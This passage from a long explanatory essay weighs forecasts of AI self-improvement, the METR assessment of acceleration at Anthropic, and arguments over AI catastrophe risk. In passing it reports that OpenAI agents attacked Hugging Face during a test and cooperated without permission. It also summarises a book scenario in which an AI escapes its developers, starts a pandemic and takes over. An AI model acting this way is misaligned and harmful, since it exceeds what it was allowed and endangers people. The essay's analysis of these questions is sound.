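with *A* starting at 1. If *ε* is zero, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *ε* is positive, every gain in *A* raises the growth rate. If it is negative, discoveries get harder faster than the systems get better at making them, and growth is slower than exponential. For any *ε* other than zero, the solution is

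*A* = (1 − *εt*)^(−1/*ε*).

When *ε* is positive, the expression in brackets reaches zero at time 1/*ε*, and *A* becomes infinite.

| Time | *ε* = −0.1 | *ε* = 0 | *ε* = 0.05 | *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 315 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 156,000 | 10 billion |
| *A* becomes infinite | never | never | at time 20 | at time 10 |

If *A* triples in a year at its initial growth rate, one unit of time is about 11 months. With *ε* at 0.1, the first doubling takes 0.67 units, and each later doubling takes 6.7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 10 units, just as Palmer's ever-smaller gains in weather forecasting added up to 14 days.

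The four columns are only about 10% apart after one unit of time, and no measure of AI ability is accurate enough to tell them apart reliably. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 3.5% if *ε* is 0.05 and by 7.2% if *ε* is 0.1. That small difference moves the explosion from time 20 to time 10. Someone who knew only that *ε* was between −0.1 and 0.1 couldn't say whether the explosion would come at time 10, at time 1,000 or never.

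### Why the curve has to bend

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. AI research might run short of good data, chips for experiments, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

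Uneven progress can have the same effect. Suppose training a model requires two computations of an hour each, and AI systems make one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total time falls from 120 minutes to just over 60, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work much more than others, which would cause growth spurts that fade unless AI also speeds up the slow parts.

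Other limits could rise as AI improves, because better systems bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. Limits also may not stop growth soon. In the last column of the table, *A* has already grown a thousandfold by time 5, so a ceiling at that point would keep *A* from becoming infinite but still allow an enormous change.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any more people or chips. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Their calculation follows a 1% gain in efficiency around the loop:

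1. The gain raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability, by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point on the index raises the effective amount of research by some percentage, *x*.
3. Each extra 1% of research eventually raises efficiency by about 1%, because both have roughly tripled every year.

The loop sustains itself if the original 1% leads to more than another 1%. This requires 0.065*x* > 1, so *x* must be above about 15%.

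Nobody has measured *x* directly. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and mid-2026, by which time the company's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. This is a 9% productivity gain per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, meaning that *ε* in the equation above was still negative. They also think that *x* is rising.

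Their answer depends on numbers that researchers dispute. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold every year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, the third step would give about 2.1%, and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. If it grows 2.5-fold, another of their estimates, the threshold would be 18%. The amount of research may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

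Historical evidence favours a negative *ε*. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but this feedback was never strong enough to remove the need for more researchers.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence from inside an AI company comes from four METR researchers, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, between August and October 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if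 the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

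Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the decision on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

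The public numbers also vary with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier years METR used for comparison.

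Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company speeding up as much. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

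METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### From 1.1 to 2.9

The growth equation shows how much the range in METR's estimates matters. In the equation, the growth rate is 1/(1 − *εt*), so its inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero when *A* becomes infinite. Suppose that feedback alone raised the growth rate to *m* times its old level over one year. The inverse fell from 1 to 1/*m* in that year. At the same speed, it will reach zero after another

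(1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*) = 1/(*m* − 1) years.

| Growth rate after one year, compared with before | Further years until the equation gives infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 |
| 1.4 times | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 1 |
| 2.9 times | 0.5 |

This is too simple to be a forecast. Anthropic also gained staff and chips during the year, some of the acceleration had other causes, and the rate may have jumped once instead of rising smoothly. The equation would also fail well before it reached infinity. Even if all its assumptions were true, the published range of estimates would allow any date from six months to ten years away.

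Forecasters moved their dates a long way after METR's report. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August update made only slight changes. Then in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

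They calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later, although the scenario's other measurable predictions had been running behind schedule. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Replacing 1.3 with 2 in the equation moves the date at which it reaches infinity from 3.3 years away to one year away. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warned that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the date.

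### Reasons for doubt

AI progress can accelerate without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a new method raises the growth rate once and the rate then holds steady, a forecast that assumes it will keep rising will give dates that are much too early.

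OpenAI's results also differed from Anthropic's. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data later in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's researchers still found AI help valuable enough that, in many cases, they used tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. The two companies may differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading, and Anthropic's missing data make it hard to tell which. Naam thinks the benchmarks are the problem, because AI agents are much less reliable on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

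Cunningham and colleagues describe a way for both sides to be partly right. AI systems could improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, while improving slowly at messier work. Test scores would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy. A forecaster would need one forecast for test scores and another for the economy, and the first could come true years before the second.

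### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, takes an outside view based on the history of economic growth. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He treats these as separate growth modes, with each change of mode making growth at least 60 times faster. Another change of that size would make the economy double every three months or less.

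Hanson therefore also thinks growth could become extremely fast, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. Past growth came from a huge number of small innovations by people across the economy, who traded with and copied one another. Hanson expects AI to follow the same pattern, so he thinks a single system is unlikely to improve itself in isolation and overtake everyone else. In his view, the whole economy would speed up, and forecasters could watch it happen.

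Yudkowsky replied that human brains hardly changed between the first farms and the first factories. In his view, the history of farming and industry shows only what a fixed kind of intelligence can achieve as its knowledge and tools improve, not what happens when the intelligence itself improves.

Hanson has only two changes of mode to learn from, which is too few to settle this. METR's findings fit his account in one respect, because staff at Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was making few fully autonomous contributions. But there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more, and a forecaster who waits for the whole economy to speed up could miss a change that starts inside one company.

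### What would be new

Most of the difficulties that recursive self-improvement adds are stronger versions of older ones. Vingean uncertainty already exists between people of unequal skill. Chaotic systems already turn tiny errors into large ones, although those errors are in the starting state rather than in *ε*. Reflexivity gets stronger too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. If companies listen, forecasts of an explosion in 2027 could fail because people believed them. The reason McCandlish gave for withholding the data was also reflexive, since publishing it could change the speed that METR was trying to measure.

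Recursive self-improvement would also make past data misleading, because the technology would change its own rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same, so a longer record gives a better forecast. But if *ε* is positive, a longer record includes more years when progress was slower. In the last column of the first table, a forecaster at time 5 who extended the average growth rate so far would predict that *A* will grow another 256-fold by time 9, but it actually grows almost ten-million-fold.

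A forecaster who knows that the rate is changing still can't correct this without knowing *ε*. Any real bottleneck would change *ε* along the way, and it wouldn't show up in the data until it had affected progress.

This difficulty arises only if *ε* is above zero. If it is below zero, AI can still make research much faster than it would be without AI, but growth slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. Forecasters could then extrapolate from past trends roughly as usual, as long as they also forecast those additions. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate is that *ε* was below zero up to mid-2026, and the public part of METR's evidence is too uncertain to show whether it has risen above zero since.

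## Should unpredictability raise or lower concern about advanced AI?

Nobody can yet say whether AI systems will start to accelerate their own development, or what would follow if they did. People who accept this disagree about what to do. Some want governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than today's. Others think such uncertain forecasts don't justify any restrictions.

### Hard calls and easy calls

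In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make one of the most pessimistic arguments about AI, though they accept that most of the future is unpredictable. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

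Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Hard calls depend on small details, according to Steven Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They include when companies will build superintelligence, by what method, and how it would outwit people. Easy calls are about where a system will end up, whatever path it takes. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, although nobody can predict how its molecules will move. The chess program Stockfish will beat you, although you can't predict its moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think the one easy call about superhuman AI is that people will by default lose control of it.

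In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares said that companies might cross the critical thresholds in one year or in ten, but that it was much easier to predict that they would eventually cross them than when.

The book tells a detailed story in which an AI system called Sable escapes from its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. But in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story isn't a prediction. Like any detailed scenario, it is unlikely to come true step by step. They are confident only about the ending, because they think many paths lead to it.

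Unpredictability is also part of why Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can't choose a system's goals precisely. Evolution favoured people who sought out fat and sugar, but nobody could have predicted from this that their descendants would want them frozen, as ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange goals. They think it could achieve almost any such goal better without humans, who use up resources and might build a rival.

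### When the end is easier to predict than the path

A forecaster can predict where a system will end up without knowing its path if differences in the starting state shrink over time, instead of growing as they do in chaotic systems. Suppose one cup of water is at 5°C and another at 50°C, in a room at 20°C. If the gap between them halves every 20 minutes, it will fall from 45 degrees to less than one degree in two hours. Someone who doesn't know which cup is which can still predict that both will end up at about 20°C.

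Some systems can end up in more than one state. A ball balanced on a ridge will come to rest in one of two valleys, and a tiny push decides which. Similarly, a bank's customers might all withdraw their money only if a newspaper predicts that they will. Even a forecaster who knows that such a system will settle down needs to know something about its path to predict where it will settle.

In chess, the ending is predictable because the stronger player keeps pushing the game towards it, whatever the opponent does. We also know how much stronger Stockfish is, because chess players have a rating system based on past games. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should on average score

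1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. An advantage of 800 points gives 0.99. This easy call therefore rests on a huge number of games between strong and weak players, as well as on the idea that better players win. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence.

### What would have to be true of AI

Human extinction would be as easy to predict as a loss to Stockfish only if AI systems had lasting goals that they acted on. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume such goals by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. The objection to the definition is fair, but it is less reassuring about the systems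 companies are now building, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did much more than predict.

Nearly all the goals that training might produce would also have to be fatal for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution to support this claim. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can pause training, test a model and change it. Companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law. Hardly anyone expected training on insecure code to make GPT-4o give malicious advice, but researchers noticed the problem and began to explain it while the model was too weak to do much damage.

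Next, the AI would have to succeed in taking over the world, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee considers the weakest part of the argument. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he points out that chess players start with equal forces, see the whole board and follow simple rules, so even a small difference in skill can be decisive. An AI system trying to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Politicians stayed in charge of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, even though the physicists were cleverer.

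Lee adds that anyone can avoid losing to a chess program by running a second copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so people could ask other AI systems for help. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to control those systems either, and that the systems might cooperate against humans. OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission when they attacked Hugging Face, but they were all taking the same company's test, and systems from rival companies may have less reason to cooperate.

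Lee also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, can predict the specific results of evolution, yet they expect a superintelligence to master biology within about a week. Lee thinks that even a superintelligence would need slow experiments. A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, replied that fusion reactors use fast but not very smart controllers to contain chaotic plasma. Such controllers need quick feedback, which an AI system could get in a computer simulation but probably not in an election. In biology, the speed of feedback would depend on how fast the experiments run.

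Each of these requirements lowers the probability of the ending. Adler reduces the argument to three claims: a superintelligence will have goals its developers didn't intend, those goals will be incompatible with human survival, and it will be able to achieve them. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is 73%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 22%. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure would require the three claims to have an average probability of over 99.8%, even if someone were certain to build superintelligence.

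Lee's and Kraus's objections rule out that level of confidence, but they don't show that any of the three claims is false. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book should be full of evidence, given its title, and isn't. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Nobody could have direct evidence of what a superintelligence would do before someone builds one, but this is also a reason for the book to express less certainty.

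### Probabilities without a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different reference class might change the result by 20%. For the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

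Another way to forecast is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones happen. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and politics.

The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

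They also argue that a good track record can't show which forecaster to trust about extinction. A forecaster who never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, would lose so few points that it could take a hundred million forecasts to notice. That is true of average scores, but a reviewer could look at the rare events separately. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is already good evidence that 1% was too high. Still, skill at forecasting floods or elections might not carry over to superintelligence.

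Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast milestones, such as test scores or economic effects. They object only to governments using probabilities of extinction, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer their own picture of the future. By "normal" they mean that AI isn't like a separate species with a will of its own. They don't mean that it's unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their claim is partly a description of today's AI, partly a prediction and partly advice on how to treat it.

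The prediction depends on how technologies spread. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan treats inventing methods, developing products and adopting them as separate stages, and notes a large gap between what models can do and how useful products are. A language model might write excellent code years before most companies reorganise their work around it. If so, the economy will change much more slowly than test scores, and people will have time to correct mistakes.

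The small effects on GDP and employment that Todd reported in October 2026 fit this view. Hanania thinks people in the AI industry were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but he is puzzled that it hasn't transformed the world as they also predicted, and he asks where the growth and job losses are.

But these small effects hardly help to choose between the two views, because even *AI 2027* didn't place the transformation before 2027. When some people adopted the "normal technology" view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves called this strange, because one product update is very little evidence about the long-term course of AI.

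Some of AI's dangers may spread quickly even if its adoption is slow. A system that escapes from its developers can do damage before any company adopts it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so slow adoption couldn't have limited the damage. That incident was very far from a threat to humanity, and it shows only that an AI system can affect the world without being adopted. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

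### Small chances and large losses

Many people who reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty still favour great caution because the possible losses are so unequal. Adler thinks even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be outlandishly high to tolerate if people could do anything about it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) stress that nobody could learn from an extinction, so people would have to act before the evidence is complete. They list unpredictability among the things that make every AI risk worse, since new abilities often appear before safety measures are ready.

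This argument depends mostly on the size of the loss. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the chance of extinction, and suppose we count only the 8.3 billion people alive today. The restriction would also do harm, such as by delaying new medicines. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying a treatment by ten years would lead to 10 million deaths if it would have prevented one death in 60, and 100 million if it would have prevented one in six.

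| Chance of extinction without the restriction | Lives saved on average | Net result if it costs 10 million lives | Net result if it costs 100 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 million | −9.6 million | −99.6 million |
| 0.38% | 15.8 million | +5.8 million | −84.2 million |
| 3% | 124.5 million | +114.5 million | +24.5 million |

The second and third rows use the medians from the 2022 tournament. If the restriction costs 10 million lives, it is worth having on either the superforecasters' estimate or the specialists', so it hardly matters that these differ by a factor of eight. If it costs 100 million, the two estimates give opposite answers. In general, the restriction is worth having if

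*p* > *C*/(*rL*),

where *p* is the chance of extinction without it, *C* its cost, *L* the loss from extinction and *r* the share of the risk that it removes. Here the threshold is 0.24% for the lower cost and 2.4% for the higher one.

The formula also shows that the argument fails if caution doesn't reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If a restriction is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, on average *r* is zero and the restriction saves no lives, however bad extinction would be.

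Some people count everyone who might ever be born, which makes *L* enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives. A restriction that lowered the risk by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, and one that raised it by one in a billion would lose as many. Nobody can tell whether a restriction raises or lowers the risk by so little, so when *L* is this large, the calculation is useful only if the effect on the risk is big enough to estimate.

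### When the probability is itself unknown

The table treats each probability as if someone knew it. Suppose instead that you are 90% sure the chance of extinction is 0.01%, but think there is a 10% chance that you have misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 10%. Your overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%.

This is a hundred times the figure you think most likely, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that you are wrong. A restriction that causes 10 million deaths therefore looks worthwhile, even though you are 90% sure that it isn't.

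People disagree about whether to average probabilities this way. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* discussed whether to use the ordinary average or a geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the highest estimates. In the example above, the geometric mean is only 0.02%, which would make the restriction look like a mistake. A geometric mean may be sensible for combining different forecasters' opinions, but the ordinary average is the right one for calculating the expected number of deaths.

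A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no natural baseline of what would happen if people did nothing, because without human activity there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of product development. A forecaster who gives a 0.38% chance of extinction has presumably assumed that people will take some precautions, so nobody should use that number to argue that the precautions are unnecessary.

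### Does ignorance favour either side?

If probabilities of catastrophe are unreliable, so are confident claims that there is no need to worry. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He agreed with them that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how they could then be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He didn't think the opposite conclusion followed either. Kraus likewise thinks uncertainty counts against the confidence of both Yudkowsky and his critics.

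Detailed stories about advanced AI are open to doubt whether they end well or badly, because they need many things to go a particular way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developers run no real safety tests and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus finds this implausible. Among the more reassuring stories, Elon Musk has suggested that an AI designed to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly that goal, and that humans aren't the most efficient way of producing knowledge. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament were reassured by the idea that an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

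Allowing for the chance of being wrong changes a very low estimate of risk proportionally more than a very high one. The person in the last example went from 0.01% to 1% after allowing a 10% chance of being badly wrong. Someone as sure as Yudkowsky was with Roose, at 99.5%, would drop to about 91% after allowing a 10% chance that the critics are right and the true figure is 10%. The optimist's hundredfold increase may be enough to change what the optimist should do, while the pessimist's decrease of less than a tenth would hardly change any decision.

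Unpredictability should therefore raise concern among people who were confident that AI is safe, and lower it slightly among those who were sure of disaster. But this depends on giving the other side a 10% chance of being right, which Narayanan and Kapoor might refuse to do. They point out that nobody would take them seriously if they predicted, without evidence, an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. There is more reason to take an AI catastrophe seriously, because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their models have already behaved in dangerous ways that nobody intended. These facts make a probability near zero hard to justify, but we can't determine from them whether it should be 1% or 20%.

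### Where the two sides really disagree

These writers all accept that nobody can forecast the details. Much of their disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus asks why the change should be so sudden. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find new problems while they are still small, and use each generation to help make the next one safe. AI safety would then improve as airline safety did, through failures that most people survive. All AI failures so far have been survivable, but that would also be true if a later one were going to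 kill everyone.

They also disagree about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict freedom, and say this is why they pay less attention to reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. Karnofsky puts it on the people who build AI. He argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that if AI systems could defeat humanity by trying, we should ask why they wouldn't be dangerous instead of why they would. Better forecasts might narrow this disagreement but wouldn't end it, because it is partly about how much risk some people may impose on others and how much liberty a government may take away to prevent it.

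The last disagreement is about what restrictions would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor the most powerful AI chips and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. They accept that this would be expensive, and compare it to the Allies' effort in the Second World War, which they estimate cost $6 trillion in today's money. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander also supports such policies, but asks whether governments should check that they would help if the risk turns out to be high.

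## How should forecasts of advanced AI be made and used, given these limits?

People who disagree about the risks of AI still have to decide how to test the next model and whether to pass a law. They can state their forecasts in ways that make errors smaller and easier to notice. They can also choose plans that work reasonably well even if the forecasts are wrong.

### Stating a forecast

The best-supported practice is to forecast a measured quantity that has followed a trend. Such forecasts did best in Mullins's sample, and the AI Digest respondents came fairly close on most benchmarks a year ahead. But people usually care more about other outcomes, such as jobs or safety. Predicting effects on jobs from a test score requires a second forecast, which has much weaker support, so forecasters should state it separately.

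Good evidence also supports forecasting over short periods and giving wider ranges for longer ones. In Farmer and Lafond's cost records, errors grow as forecasts look further ahead, and even superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions less than a year ahead. If a forecaster knows that the 80% task horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, but not whether it doubles every four months or every seven, the range is 10 to 25 hours after one year and 109 to 1,587 hours after three. The three-year range runs from under three weeks of full-time work to more than nine months.

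The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, shows how quickly forecasts of AI progress go out of date. In February it projected that AI systems could complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028, assuming that their time horizon, the length of task they can complete, doubles every seven months. By May, METR had already measured a time horizon long enough for such projects. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which the report's writers published in Transformer, concedes that a yearly review is too slow.

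Combining forecasts helps because, whatever happens, the averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the individual forecasts do on average. Brier scores are squared errors, so lower is better, and large errors are penalised heavily. If two people give 20% and 60% to an event that happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average of their forecasts, 40%, scores 0.36. Combining forecasts also worked in the 2022 tournament, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as both groups' underestimates of AI's progress in mathematics.

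Forecasters should also say which policies they are assuming, since people may react to their forecasts. The case for this is mostly theoretical, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met. Such a forecast can still show which development to watch. In a pilot study that the safety report cites, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. Their estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

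There is little direct evidence that forecasters become more accurate by publishing what would change their minds, but doing so makes it harder to excuse a wrong forecast. An invented forecast that follows all this advice might read: "If no leading company pauses training for more than three months, the best 80% horizon on METR's spring 2026 tasks will be between 8 and 30 hours in May 2027 (80% probability). If it is still under six hours in January 2027, our doubling times were too short."

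Companies rarely commit themselves so precisely. One of the better examples is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. On 19 October 2026 it reported having reached the goal on 6 October. The goal had a date and a test, but Anthropic graded it itself, and had said only that it had "moderate confidence", a phrase that Sherman Kent's colleagues would probably have taken to mean different odds.

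### Deciding without probabilities

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Uncertainty is called deep when people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) claims that more data can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI, where a single METR report moved several forecasters' dates by years. However, more data hasn't brought agreement.

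Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for such cases called robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. When RAND researchers did this for a water agency in southern California, they found that its plan was most vulnerable if the climate became much drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then look for ways to protect itself against that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

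A simpler method compares regrets. Suppose a government has to choose between light and strict rules for AI companies. These invented scores show how well each policy would turn out, and higher is better:

| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 | 8 | −40 |
| Strict rules | 6 | 7 | −10 |

A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score in the same column:

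| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict rules | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here it selects strict rules without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Someone who did use probabilities, and thought the first two columns equally likely, would choose strict rules only if they put the chance of acceleration above about 8%. Minimax regret selects strict rules even if that chance is one in a million.

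The rule can therefore give a lot of power to whoever writes the list of scenarios. An opponent of strict rules could add a fourth column in which strict rules let a reckless foreign company take the lead, with a score of −5 for light rules and −60 for strict ones. The largest regret for strict rules would then be 55, and light rules would win. RAND's method is harder to manipulate, because analysts test many more cases and can work out how likely the bad ones would have to be to change the decision.

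With the original three columns, a third policy could do better than both. The government could start with light rules, prepare strict ones and bring them in if progress accelerates. If watching and preparing takes one point off each score and the strict rules arrive slightly late, the scores might be 9, 7 and −13, and the largest regret would be only 3. But if the strict rules arrive too late to help, the last score falls to −41 and the largest regret rises to 31.

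### London's flood defences

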